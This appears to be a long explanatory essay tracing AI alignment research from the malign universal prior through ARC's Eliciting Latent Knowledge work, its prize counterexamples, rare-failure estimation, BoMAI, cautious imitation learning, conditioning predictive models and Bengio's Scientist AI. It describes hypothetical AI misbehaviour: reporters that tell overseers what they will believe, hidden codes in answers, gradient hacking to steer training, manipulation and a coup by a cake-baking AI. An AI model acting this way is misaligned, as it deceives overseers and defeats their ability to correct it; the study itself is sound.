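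The translator can lose its advantage in simplicity when objects are larger. To use invented figures, suppose it takes one bit per cell to write down the smallest square that contains an object. A glider, a pattern of five live cells that moves diagonally, fits in a three-by-three square and takes 9 bits. If people's rule for how gliders behave takes 60 bits, the translator is simpler. A moving object that fills a square 200 cells wide takes 40,000 bits, but people's rule for it might still take only 60, because they know only that something large moves steadily in one direction. A penalty on complexity would then favour the human simulator.

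Penalizing computing time works somewhat better. To answer even one question, a human simulator has to reason through a person's whole model of the world, while the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. Christiano had suggested this kind of penalty earlier, in *Inaccessible Information*. The breaker replies that reasoning in the human model may be fairly easy on the training questions, and that looking up the truth in an enormous predictor could take longer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* treats this reply as less decisive than the earlier ones and leaves open whether a cleverly chosen set of difficult questions could give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

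They also considered penalizing the reporter for relying on results that the predictor computes late. The direct translator can report a theft as soon as the predictor has predicted it, while the human simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor produces last. But suppose a skilled thief first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and only later decides whether to steal it. Once the predictor has predicted the tampering, a reporter can infer that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it is. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it finds good evidence that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. This reporter will miss thefts hidden by tampering, which are the ones people most need to hear about.

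### Two lines of ancestry

The text of the ELK report never uses the terms "universal prior" or "Solomonoff", but it mentions imitative generalization, Barnes's name for learning the prior, more than twenty times. Aliens who simulate our universe appear once, in a helpful role, when the report compares reading a predictor's Bayes net to receiving the simulation's code from the aliens who run it. Discovering that code through ordinary science might take tens of thousands of years, but people who already had it might need only a few years to work out which parts corresponded to familiar things.

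The best evidence that eliciting latent knowledge descends from the malign prior argument is a short account of how Christiano became interested in the problem. He started from a case in which "gradient descent produces a competent consequentialist", meaning that training builds an agent that chooses its outputs for their effects. This led him to imitative generalization as a way to learn what the agent knows instead of training the agent itself. The most obvious difficulty was ontology identification, the problem of matching an AI's model of the world to a person's. People could have the agent's entire model and still not know whether its plans were dangerous.

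The authors use the example of Cakey, an AI trained to bake delicious cakes, to explain how the two ideas fit together. Once it is clever enough, Cakey stages a coup and forces everyone to give its cakes the highest rating forever. To avoid this, people could use imitative generalization to search for instructions that would let them bake equally good cakes themselves with AI assistance. But the best instructions might amount to "run this physics simulation", with no indication of where the people in the simulation are or whether they are alive. ELK would supply that information, so people could judge the futures that the simulation predicts and use their judgments to train a safer AI.

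*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the same difficulty as a counterexample to imitative generalization. If a search finds the changes to a person's model of the world that best predict the data, the resulting model might no longer contain a diamond or a robber. So even if learning the prior solved its other technical problems, people might have an excellent model that they couldn't question about the things they cared about.

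*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (ELK) doesn't say where its concern about a consequentialist came from. Christiano had raised this concern about the universal prior in 2016 and about learned algorithms in 2018. In July 2020 he named the 2016 argument as one of his reasons for wanting a better prior, and the method he proposed for finding one became imitative generalization. So there is good evidence for each step from the malign prior to ELK, although the report doesn't trace the whole sequence. The concern could also have come from discussions of agents that arise inside trained networks, which made no reference to simulated universes. On this subject, the report cites *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a well-known paper about such agents.

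*Inaccessible Information* also connects the malign prior argument to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The direct translator closely resembles M*, the model that explains what it knows, and the human simulator resembles BAD, which follows the instrumental policy of giving whatever answer will score best. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* doesn't use the names M* and BAD or make this comparison itself.

The comparison isn't exact. BAD was simple because it reused what the model already knew about people, whereas the human simulator in the main ELK examples carries its own model of how people reason. In an appendix, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" discusses the version that reuses knowledge and explains the move away from it. Even if engineers stopped the reporter from borrowing the predictor's knowledge of people, a reporter with its own model of people might still be simpler than the direct translator.

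This part of ELK's history doesn't depend much on the malign prior. *Inaccessible Information* came partly from Christiano's search for cases that iterated amplification couldn't handle, and ELK has a similar origin. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says that Christiano had looked for obstacles to debate and amplification, and had concluded that the most severe difficulties would remain even if those methods worked as intended.

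ELK also has a source older than the malign prior argument, in MIRI's work on ontology identification. Long before Christiano and his colleagues, researchers there asked how an AI could keep pursuing a goal that people had defined in terms of one model of the world after it started using a different one. For example, if someone defines a goal in terms of solid objects, it has to be translated for an AI that reasons about atoms. The earliest account that Christiano and his colleagues knew of is *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. They also say that Yudkowsky had discussed essentially the same counterexample as their human simulator, although he put more emphasis on errors in the training data.

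Christiano and colleagues ask readers who find ELK important to give MIRI's researchers "significant epistemic credit" for this earlier work. They considered calling their report "narrow ontology identification", but chose a new name partly because they thought machine-learning researchers would find it more meaningful. Their aim was also more limited than that of much of the MIRI work, since they wanted correct answers only to questions that people already understand, such as whether someone has tampered with a camera, and not to questions about borderline cases.

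On this evidence, the malign prior influenced how Christiano arrived at ELK more than the problem itself. MIRI had already studied how to translate between an AI's model and a person's, a problem that can arise without a malicious agent. But the malign prior helps explain why Christiano wanted to extract an agent's knowledge without creating the agent. That goal was his reason for pursuing imitative generalization, and it made the translation problem urgent for him.

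### What happened to the distant attackers

The ELK report lacks most of the 2016 argument's distinctive features. It has no civilizations in simple universes trying to influence the people who use a predictor, no anthropic update, and no weights calculated from the lengths of programs. In its SmartVault example, the danger comes from ordinary thieves and from the vault's own search for actions that look good on camera.

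The predictions also differ in accuracy. In the main SmartVault example, the predictor predicts the video correctly, but the video leaves out something important. In the malign prior argument, the prediction is false because agents inside a hypothesis have chosen to corrupt it.

A direct translator might not help with a corrupted prediction. Suppose a predictor contained a simulated civilization that predicted the camera's data honestly for years and then lied about one important plan. A translator that read the civilization's false account of the vault would translate the lie. To get the truth, the reporter would have to find out what the inhabitants knew, including that they were lying.

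"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" comes closest to this case in an appendix on learned optimizers, which are trained models that search for good plans or train further models inside themselves. The authors suggest using imitative generalization to learn an optimizer's internal model directly, so that people could use that model in place of the optimizer. They are sceptical of simply training the optimizer to answer questions, because a sufficiently powerful one would probably know whether an input could have appeared in training and might behave very differently on inputs that couldn't. This is similar to the treacherous turn in the 2016 argument.

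The authors postponed work on learned optimizers because they thought it would be very hard to make progress without first solving the simpler case, ontology identification. They didn't know how much of the problem they were postponing, and estimated that ontology identification might be anything from 5% to 50% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

Earlier in 2021, Christiano had explained why he expected one solution to cover both ordinary failures and very strange ones. His main example was gradient hacking, in which a model that understands its own training behaves so as to steer that training off course. The model could deliberately perform badly when training starts to move it toward better values, so that training reverses the change.

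Christiano imagined a question-answering system that knew everything the model knew. Engineers could ask it what loss, or training penalty, the model's current state should receive. The system would know about the sabotage and could recommend a low loss for the state the model was trying to make look bad. A model can carry out this attack only if it has a detailed understanding of its own training, which the question-answering system would share.

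He made a similar argument about plans that take generations. Suppose an AI understands microscopic life and people don't. It might spend many years gaining power in ways people couldn't observe. But to plan that far ahead, it must be able to predict the distant consequences of its actions, and a question-answering system that generalizes equally well could tell people about those consequences. This is the idea behind ascription universality.

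Christiano wasn't sure that his answer to gradient hacking would work, and he strongly suspected that the final method would look quite different. He didn't apply the reasoning to the universal prior, though it would extend naturally to simulated civilizations. This probably helps explain why "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" could leave out distant attackers without first refuting the 2016 argument. But the reasoning requires a method that works on agents inside the predictor, and the paper postpones that part of the problem.

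An appendix to "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" returns to a use of prediction that first made the malign prior worrying. It proposes a way for an AI that answers only simple factual questions to pursue what people ultimately want. A person would choose which possible version of themselves, a day from now, they would most trust to make decisions. That future person would choose a later one, and so on through a long sequence. The AI would then act on its prediction of what the last person would approve of. As in Christiano's 2012 proposal, a great deal depends on a forecast that nobody can check in time.

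The authors do worry that someone could manipulate the people in this sequence. In their example, an AI that wants paperclips designs a ten-second advertisement, and five years after watching it, a person decides to devote their life to making paperclips. The authors hope to detect this by comparing many possible futures that seemed equally good beforehand, since in almost all of them the person saw a different advertisement and doesn't care about paperclips. This could protect people from subtle persuasion, but it relies on accurate predictions of all those futures, so it wouldn't work if agents inside the predictor had corrupted it.

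### What the prize competition found

When the report appeared, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that ELK had a solution that would work in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited other researchers to propose solutions. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000.

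ARC gave prizes to proposals that it thought overcame all the counterexamples it had published, and then described new situations in which they would fail. A prize therefore didn't mean that a proposal solved ELK. The table lists some of the main approaches.

| Proposed approach | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The reporter uses that state as a source of random numbers and picks among stories that people would believe |
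| Reward answers that help another AI with a task | The reporter hides a code in details that people can't check |
| Penalize large changes in the answers after small changes in the predictor's state | Honest answers may change abruptly too, for example if the predictor stores facts as sentences and adds the word "not" |
| Penalize the reporter for reading many parts of the predictor | A small part of the predictor may reveal what people will believe before it reveals what is true |
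| Change the predictor's state and check that the answers change sensibly | The reporter reads the change as a coded instruction and works out what a person would expect to follow |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually more complex predictors | The predictor starts to use a completely new method, and simulating people is the easiest way to handle it |

The main difficulty with rewarding a reporter for being useful to another AI was that the reporter could hide a code in its answers. Engineers could remove simple codes by ignoring the wording of the answers and checking that they were consistent. But people are often unsure about many details, especially when tampering is possible, and a reporter could choose those details to carry a message while still describing a believable world. The Alignment Research Center considered this a substantial additional assumption about what the reporter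 could do, so it gave prizes to proposals that failed only in this way.

Another proposal let the predictor save effort by passing some of its work to an AI that reasons with the human model of the world. To get useful help, the predictor would apparently have to describe the world honestly in human terms. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that describes an invented world, where a computer in the corner is running a calculation whose result is important for what happens next. The other AI then works on that calculation, which is the one the predictor needed done. This resembles Kosoy's 2016 example of the alien superintelligence Mu, although ARC doesn't draw the comparison and its counterexample involves no distant attacker.

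The results don't show that ELK is impossible. Most of the counterexamples assume that simulating people is much simpler and faster than direct translation, and nobody knows whether this would hold for a real system. Most submissions explored approaches ARC had already considered, although several contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to ARC.

### From honest answers to rare catastrophes

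In the ELK report, the authors were probably most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent with one another. The direct translator's answers are consistent because they describe the predictor's consistent picture of the world, while the human simulator's are consistent largely because it searches for a story that a person would find consistent. If engineers could identify why a reporter's answers were consistent, they might be able to tell the two reporters apart even when their answers were identical. The authors admitted that they didn't know how to define a reason.

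ARC's later work can be read as an attempt to supply that definition. In July 2023, Filan interviewed Xu about mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for unusual processes inside a neural network in the hope of warning of a treacherous turn. In the SmartVault, the camera normally shows a diamond because a diamond is there. If it shows one because a picture of a diamond is in front of the camera, the usual explanation no longer applies, and a detector could raise an alarm without translating everything the predictor knows.

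To make this precise, ARC needed a theory of explanations that are less strict than mathematical proofs. Xu and his colleagues had begun to develop one in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*. People often estimate a probability by assuming that events are unrelated until they find a connection. For example, if two parts of a machine each fail once in a thousand days, a first guess is that both will fail on the same day once in a million days. Someone who discovers that the parts share a power supply will revise the estimate. ARC wanted rules for this kind of reasoning that could also apply to the inside of a neural network.

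A related project at the Alignment Research Center estimates how often a model will do something extremely rare. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* presents this as a possible way to prevent a model's worst behaviour, including deceiving the people who train it. The first experiments compared ways of estimating how often a language model would choose a particular unlikely word or word fragment. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this work, reports that methods using information from inside the model did better than running it on random inputs.

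The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes the goal as estimating the average of C(M(x)) over inputs x, where M(x) is what the model does and C detects whether it is catastrophic. If C is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, this average is the probability of a catastrophe. Random testing measures this probability poorly when catastrophes are rare. If a model causes a catastrophe on one input in a billion, a million random tests have a 99.9% chance of finding no catastrophe.

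The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) work in 2025 and 2026 has concentrated on estimating such averages from a network's structure, much as one can calculate that two fair dice will average 7 in total without throwing them. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* sets out the "matching sampling principle", a conjecture that some method of this kind can always do at least as well as random sampling when accuracy is averaged over random networks of a given design.

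The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a basic type of neural network, with random weights, without running it. For networks with wide layers, the estimates were more accurate than those from sampling, both in theory and in practice. The center has since started a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve the method.

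These networks are far simpler than the systems ARC is worried about, because they haven't yet learned anything from training. ARC's larger aim is still to find explanations of how neural networks behave and use them to detect and correct misalignment, as its executive director writes in *returning to arc*.

ARC's recent work is relevant to manipulated predictors, although it doesn't appear to be aimed at them. A predictor that makes errors only on one important decision will look safe in ordinary tests. A reliable estimate of rare failures could reveal the danger, whether the errors came from a simulated civilization or from a goal the model acquired in training. This would address the weakness that Kokotajlo found in learning the prior. But the method needs a catastrophe detector. If the catastrophe is a theft that looks harmless on camera, building the detector requires much the same knowledge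 that ELK was supposed to provide.

### A formal version in 2026

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) returns to the original question and formalizes it with causal influence diagrams, which resemble Bayes nets but also include an agent's decisions and rewards. The arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when making it. A fact is latent for the developers if they can't observe it, so the reward they give can't depend on it directly.

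Their definition of honesty compares an agent's answer with its own beliefs. If the agent observes o, its answer y to a question about Y is honest when

Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = z | o) for every possible answer z

Here Pr stands for the agent's own probabilities. An answer is truthful if it is correct, so an honest agent can still be wrong. The authors prove that under suitable conditions honest and truthful answers are the same, because a sufficiently capable agent with enough information always has a correct best guess.

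They then consider an agent that learns to judge whether computer code contains errors. Suppose a human engineer labels all the training examples correctly. An honest agent will match the labels, and so will an agent that reports whatever the engineer would conclude. They call the second agent an evaluation simulator, and it corresponds to the human simulator. The two agents differ only on code with an error too subtle for the engineer to catch. If the honest agent assigns a 95% chance to an error and the engineer would assign 10% (both figures are invented), the honest agent reports an error and the evaluation simulator doesn't.

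The main theorem concerns training methods that do not favor any one of the agents that perform equally well in training. Such a method may produce an evaluation simulator if the evaluator is always right during training but can be wrong in some other situation. Another theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict. Every agent that earns the highest reward under all conditions is then an evaluation simulator, because copying the mistakes earns more reward than being honest.

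The word "impossibility" in the title is stronger than the main theorem. Friedl and colleagues prove that these methods can't guarantee honesty, but they don't calculate how often training would produce a dishonest agent. The result also doesn't rule out methods that favour some agents over others, such as the ELK report's penalties on complexity and computing time. Whether those methods work depends on which agent they favour when more than one fits the data, which was also the central question about the universal prior.

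The paper assumes that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, which removes the problem of ontology identification. It acknowledges that without this assumption it may be hard even to define an honest answer, since a question could refer to something that has no counterpart in the agent's model.

Their paper covers part of the danger in the malign prior argument. It discusses agents that perform well in training but pursue a different goal in new situations, which is how a treacherous turn would look from outside. But its main text doesn't discuss agents inside a predictor's hypotheses who corrupt the predictor's beliefs. Under the paper's definition of honesty, an AI would still be honest if it accurately reported beliefs that such agents had corrupted. The paper doesn't count this case as a successful solution, because it also requires the AI to perform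 optimally under every change in its environment, but it doesn't propose a way to build such an AI.

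## How did the argument affect plans that rely on a powerful predictor?

An honest report of a predictor's beliefs doesn't help people if hostile agents have corrupted those beliefs. Some researchers therefore kept the predictor in their plans and tried to limit the harm a hostile hypothesis could do through it. Evan Hubinger had pointed out that better training would not be enough.

Alignment researchers often distinguish outer from inner alignment. An objective is outer aligned if people would be happy with a system that fully achieved it, and a system is inner aligned if it is really pursuing its objective. One of Hubinger's readers thought the malign universal prior was a clear failure of inner alignment, since people wanted unbiased predictions and got an optimizer that only looked like a predictor. Hubinger replied that he judged outer alignment by what happens when a system optimizes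 its objective perfectly. The best possible score on a prediction objective should require something like Bayesian inference on the universal prior, so if that inference is malign, the objective is not outer aligned.

This depends on what "perfect" means. A predictor that knew every future answer would not be malign, because a lie told by a simulated civilization would be a wrong prediction and score badly. Hubinger's optimum is the best a reasoner can do before the answer arrives, starting from the universal prior. A participant in the discussion of *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* reached a similar conclusion, calling malign agents inside a predictor "an indicator that we have not correctly specified what-we-want". On this view, designers have to change the prior or restrict how the system acts on its predictions, and Michael Cohen tried each in turn.

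### A sealed room and a charge for memory

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an idealized agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and BoMAI gets no reward for the remaining steps. It is designed to maximize only the reward in the current episode and can't affect the outside world until that episode is over, so it should have no incentive to seek power there.

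But BoMAI has to learn how its world works, and two models may fit everything it has seen. In one, the reward is the number the operator types. In the other, it is the number stored in a certain memory cell, which somebody could alter later. The models make identical predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory, so which one BoMAI adopts depends on its prior. If it adopted the memory-cell model, it might try to trick the operator into arranging the tampering after leaving the room.

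Cohen and his co-authors gave each world-model a prior weight that shrinks with its use of memory:

weight of a model ∝ β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1

Here ℓ is the number of memory cells the model may use during an episode; memory used between episodes doesn't count. A harmless model can keep the outside world frozen during an episode and update it afterwards, but a dangerous model must compute how BoMAI's actions change the outside world before it can calculate the reward, which should take more cells. If β is 1/2 and the dangerous model needs 50 extra cells (an invented figure), it starts with a disadvantage of 2^50 to 1.

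The safety result depends on the paper's Space Requirements Assumption, which says that any sufficiently accurate world-model that isn't "benign" uses more memory than the true one. A world-model is benign if the rewards it predicts don't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions caused in the same episode. If the assumption holds, then as β approaches zero, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models approaches 1. As support, the paper reports that memory use rose with the size of the environment among agents with above-median scores on a public leaderboard. The paper calls this a proof of concept, and it is thin evidence for a claim about models of the whole world. A later paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), also relies on limiting memory and notes that the result needs this instead of a limit on time.

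The 2019 paper doesn't cite the malign prior argument, and its prior was meant to remove an incentive, not to keep out simulated civilizations. The argument did come up while Cohen was revising the work. He had offered prizes for comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, his forum post about an earlier version. The largest, $120, went to Wei Dai for a comment on how briefly simulated aliens who predict accurately could be described. Christiano won $35 for suggesting that simulated aliens could turn simple world-models into fast approximations. Cohen replaced the prior before the paper appeared at a conference in 2020. The paper acknowledges both men's feedback.

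The new prior doesn't obviously exclude the aliens. They could do their thinking between episodes, when the prior doesn't penalize memory use, and leave a compact set of instructions for the next episode. The theorem would still hold, since any given deceiver can cause trouble only a finite number of times, but even one of those times may be disastrous. The BoMAI paper gives only informal arguments about how the system would behave before it became safe.

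BoMAI also has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Christiano won another prize for this objection, which anticipates BAD in *Inaccessible Information*. He thought people with such a system would quickly fall behind others whose AI advisers gave them better answers.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen's other design copies a person instead of pursuing a reward. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that considers many models of how a human demonstrator chooses actions. Each model gives every possible action a probability. The imitator ranks the models by their weight after the evidence so far, then keeps each model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and every model ranked above it.

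The imitator then takes the most cautious estimate for each action and uses whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator:

P(imitator takes action a) = the smallest π(a) among models in the top set

P(imitator asks) = θ = 1 − the sum of these smallest values over all actions

Suppose one leading model gives "left" a probability of 0.7 and "right" 0.3, while another gives them 0.5 each. The imitator goes left with probability 0.5, goes right with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.2. If one model gives "left" a probability of 1 and another gives "right" a probability of 1, the imitator always asks.

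This is a direct defence against a treacherous turn. As long as the true model is in the top set, the imitator acting alone is never more likely than the demonstrator to take a given action. In the worked example at the start, the malign hypothesis had about a million times the weight of the honest one. With α set to one in two million, the honest hypothesis would still be in the top set. The imitator would then ask the demonstrator what to do at the important decision, because the two hypotheses would predict completely different actions.

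Cohen and colleagues prove several results about this procedure. They assume that the true model has some prior weight w, greater than zero. The probability that it stays in the top set forever is at least

1 − α/w

so α has to be much smaller than w. The imitator also asks less and less often. If |A| is the number of possible actions, then

expected value of Σ θ³, summed over all time ≤ s, where s = |A| · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12)

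The imitator may never stop asking altogether, but the chance that it asks has to shrink for this sum to remain finite.

The main safety theorem concerns any bad event that might happen within t steps. It assumes that the world and the demonstrator react in the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose an action. Let p be the probability of the event if the demonstrator acted the whole time. The probability that it happens under the imitator while the true model stays in the top set is at most

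t²s / (27 · [log z − log log(1 + z)]³), where z = (t²s / 27p)^(1/3)

An event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. The bound approaches zero as p does.

It does so very slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of p. Suppose there are two possible actions and a thousand steps, the true model has a prior weight of 1%, and α is 0.1%. To guarantee a risk below 1% under the imitator, the demonstrator's risk would have to be below about 1 in 10^3,400,000. No human demonstrator is that safe, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee with these figures.

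The imitator did much better in a small simulation. It learned to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million models of the demonstrator. Over 32,768 steps it asked an average of about 487 questions, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. For the same settings, the limit s has 51 digits. Cohen thought the bounds could be made much tighter and invited help.

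### How many questions would it need?

Cohen announced the work in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, and presented the design there as a way to limit what mesa-optimizers (learned optimizers) could accomplish. The paper doesn't cite the malign prior argument, but commenters on the post soon began discussing it.

Christiano appears to have written a reply asking how many questions the imitator would need to ask. In the reply's example, there are N models of a person, one correct and the rest treacherous, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, all the treacherous models recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single treacherous model objects to the correct action and the rest support it. Because one model disagrees with the rest every time, the imitator can't tell which decision is the dangerous one and has to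 ask about all N. If the models start with equal weight w, that is 1/w questions.

If a correct model of a person took only 100 bits to describe, its prior weight w might be 2^(−100), and the imitator could need to ask more than 10^30 questions. Describing a real person would take far more bits. An ordinary Bayesian predictor's total error grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, which would be 100 here, but that bound gave no protection against simulated civilizations.

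Cohen agreed with the conclusion and said that the bound he had proved was even worse. But he thought the example was unrealistic, because each early observation should eliminate a large share of the wrong models, which keeps the number of questions low. The difficult stage comes later, when the remaining models can all predict well and some are choosing when to deceive. The important comparison is then between the weight of the correct model and the weight of the treacherous ones.

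Another participant, apparently Vanessa Kosoy, proposed a procedure that depends on this comparison. Suppose every model gives a definite answer, 0 or 1. Let ε be an upper limit on the total weight of malign models and δ a lower limit on the weight of the true one. The system answers on its own only if the models behind one answer outweigh those behind the other by more than ε, or if every surviving model agrees. Otherwise it asks, and then discards the models that were wrong. In the first case, malign models don't have enough weight to have changed the result. In the second, the true model is among those that agree. The number of questions is roughly

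log(1/ε) + ε/δ

While the surviving weight is large compared with ε, each question eliminates about half of it, which gives the logarithm. After that, each question still removes at least one model of weight δ or more. In the worked example, ε would be about 2^(−330) and δ about 2^(−350), so the system would need to ask about 330 questions and then a million more. Answering them would take a lot of work, but people could conceivably do it.

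Christiano, if the reply is his, agreed that this settled the question for a predictor of this kind and a human who always behaves predictably. But he thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ was 2^100 or more. He also worried that an efficient AI would normally run only its best hypothesis, so checking all the others could multiply the computation it needed by a similar factor. And if many AI systems stopped to ask at the same moment, the delay might be dangerous.

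Kosoy then suggested a prior that would make ε/δ smaller. Much of the malign hypothesis's advantage comes from the bridge rule, the part of a hypothesis that connects the physical world to the data. The new prior would still favor simple physics, but it would favor bridge rules that are easy to compute instead of ones that are easy to describe. A long description of where the camera is would then barely lower an honest hypothesis's probability. Christiano found this approach frightening because an attacker could exploit any gap the designers missed. He preferred a system that could notice any improvement on its prior that an agent inside one of its hypotheses could notice, the aim he had called plan A in 2020.

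### When the predictor suspects an AI

A predictor can also give people a hostile agent's output without any simulated universe. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and his co-authors, considers using a powerful predictive model by conditioning it, which means describing a situation and having the model predict what would follow. People might, for example, ask for a plan to reduce the risks of AI and then carry it out. But if the model assigns a high probability to an AI system having written the text, it will predict what that AI would write. If the imagined AI is malign, its plan may be a trap. The paper calls this simulation risk.

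The risk grows as people ask for better plans. Suppose the model predicts that AI systems write 1% of documents that look like plans. If people ask for a plan that only one human author in a million could have written, but one AI in a hundred could, the probability that the author is an AI is about 99%. If they ask for a plan that one human author in ten and every AI could have written, the probability is only about 9%.

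Asking for less is therefore one remedy. Anything in the description that makes a human author more likely, such as a date before capable AI existed, should also help. *Conditioning Predictive Models* mostly proposes strategies meant to reduce simulation risk without increasing other risks, but it expects that people will eventually have to accept more of one risk to reduce another. The other risks include a predictor that is itself a deceptive agent, and harmful advice from the people whose writing it predicts.

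Even with better wording, conditioning works well mainly when the model assigns a low probability to a malign superintelligence already existing. If that probability is well below 50%, conditioning on a good outcome can do much better than just hoping for one. If it is high, almost any request may lead the model to predict the superintelligence's output.

The danger resembles Kosoy's 2016 example of Mu, the alien superintelligence. In both cases, the predictor's beliefs about where its data come from allow a hostile agent to influence the output. But the agents in *Conditioning Predictive Models* could be ordinary AI systems in our world, and the predictor may be right to suspect that its data come from them. This makes the problem easier to take seriously than the 2016 version, and it illustrates Hubinger's point that accurate prediction can be unsafe. He had already drawn on the malign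 prior argument in his 2019 post on minimal circuits.

### Bengio's predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, has founded a nonprofit called LawZero to build a predictor that he calls Scientist AI. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, he compares it to the laws of physics, which determine what happens but have no preference about it. The system would estimate

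P(Y | X, D)

where Y is a statement in ordinary language, X is the context and D is all the training data. This is the Bayesian posterior, the probability a reasoner should give Y after starting from some prior and taking account of the data. A neural network would learn to approximate it.

Bengio gives two reasons to expect a predictor without goals. First, the posterior itself has none. Training must not reward the system for reducing its future errors after people start using it, because it could do that by influencing the people who run it. Second, training is unlikely to produce an agent by accident on the way to the posterior. He measures agency by how precisely a system has to choose its actions. In the game of Go, perhaps one move in a hundred is good enough against a reasonable opponent, and a game takes about a hundred moves. Random play would win with a probability of 10^(−200),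 so a winning policy scores about 664 bits. He argues that predictors that bias their predictions skilfully enough to be dangerous are exponentially rare among all possible predictors.

The malign prior argument challenges both reasons. If the prior favors short programs, agents may control the posterior, and a network that approximates the posterior more closely will only reproduce their influence more accurately. Bengio assumes a fairly uninformative prior, so whether the argument applies to his plan depends largely on what "uninformative" means in practice.

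Counting predictors can also be misleading, because a short program can produce skilled behavior. By Bengio's measure, winning a thousand games of Go would take about 664,000 bits. A program that searched through possible moves could be much shorter and still win them all, if running time didn't matter. Christiano's simulated civilizations are an extreme case, since a few simple laws of physics produce all their skill. Bengio's argument is therefore much stronger if training picks at random among the predictors that fit the data than if it favors simple ones.

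Bengio discusses ELK, which connects his work indirectly to the malign prior. He says he has a partial answer to ELK. His team would rewrite the training data so that every statement in it is true. A proven theorem could appear as a fact, but a social media post would appear only as something a person wrote. People could then request answers in the form reserved for facts, and the system would be less likely to imitate what a person would say.

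The system would answer each question with true, false or unknown. Bengio argues that with enough data and computing power, its confident answers would be reliable because it would train only on statements whose truth is certain. It might still say "unknown" about something it knew, which is why he doesn't claim to have solved ELK. He thinks this is enough for safety, because people can refuse to take an action unless the system is confident that the action is safe. Future harm is rarely certain either way, so they would ask about its probability, for example whether the posterior probability of harm is between 0.9 and 0.95, because that statement is definitely true or false.

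Making every training statement true removes the human errors that would have favored the ELK report's human simulator, but people could still be confidently wrong about something outside the training data. Friedl and colleagues' main theorem covers this situation, so something else would have to make training favor honest models. Bengio expects the way language generalizes to do this, since a system that understands "is true" in many familiar statements should apply it correctly to new ones. When an audience member asked which part of the plan might be hardest, he said he couldn't completely rule out that the meaning of the system's statements would drift from what people mean by the same words. He suggested testing for this by comparing the system's use of language with that of an ordinary language model.

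## How does infra-Bayesian physicalism try to stop the attack?

Vanessa Kosoy expected the attack to threaten any sufficiently powerful AI that is "cartesian", meaning that its hypotheses refer directly to its own observations and actions, as if it stood outside the physical world. She thought that most discussions of the malign prior had blamed the wrong part of the predictor. Xu had called the Solomonoff prior strange and its notion of simplicity unintuitive, and had suggested that a speed prior might help. Kosoy argued in a review of his post that the attack is more robust than this suggests.

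She explained this with a story. Seven wizards summon a highly intelligent being with no memories to save their world. The being soon understands the laws of that world better than any of its scholars, but it can't explain why it is the summoned being and not one of the wizards or a milkmaid, because the laws don't single out anyone's point of view. So the being studies which simple universes produce intelligent life and what that life tends to want, a subject Kosoy calls metacosmology. It finds many civilizations that would have a reason to simulate a world like this one from the summoned being's point of view. Since a simulation would explain why it has that point of view, the being concludes that it is in one and decides to serve whoever runs it.

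The story requires the being to prefer simple explanations, have a cartesian point of view and be intelligent enough to do metacosmology. It doesn't require Solomonoff induction. Kosoy thought that every powerful agent needs to prefer simple explanations. She also thought it dangerous to assume that an AI would be too weak for metacosmology, because a more capable version might be able to do it. That leaves the cartesian point of view as the condition to remove.

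### What the bridge rule costs

A cartesian hypothesis has to predict the agent's observations, so it needs both a description of the physical world and a bridge rule that connects that world to the data. In the worked count near the start, the honest hypothesis's bridge rule took 150 bits, which covered finding the camera and decoding its signal. The simulated inhabitants' output channel took only 60 bits, because they can write their data wherever in their world is easiest to describe.

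An early plan for removing this disadvantage appears in the comments under Taylor's 2017 post. This two-tier proposal, apparently Kosoy's, would first make the true hypothesis about as probable as the hostile ones, then act cautiously where the hypotheses disagree.

For the first tier, the comment in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* suggests letting hypotheses refer to the agent's own source code using few bits. An honest hypothesis could then pick out the place in spacetime where this code is running, instead of describing the camera's position. Designers might also supply models of physics, or even bridge rules, that hypotheses could use with few extra bits. A simulated copy of the agent runs the same code, so the hostile hypothesis would get shorter too. But the two hypotheses would be much closer in length, which is all the first tier requires.

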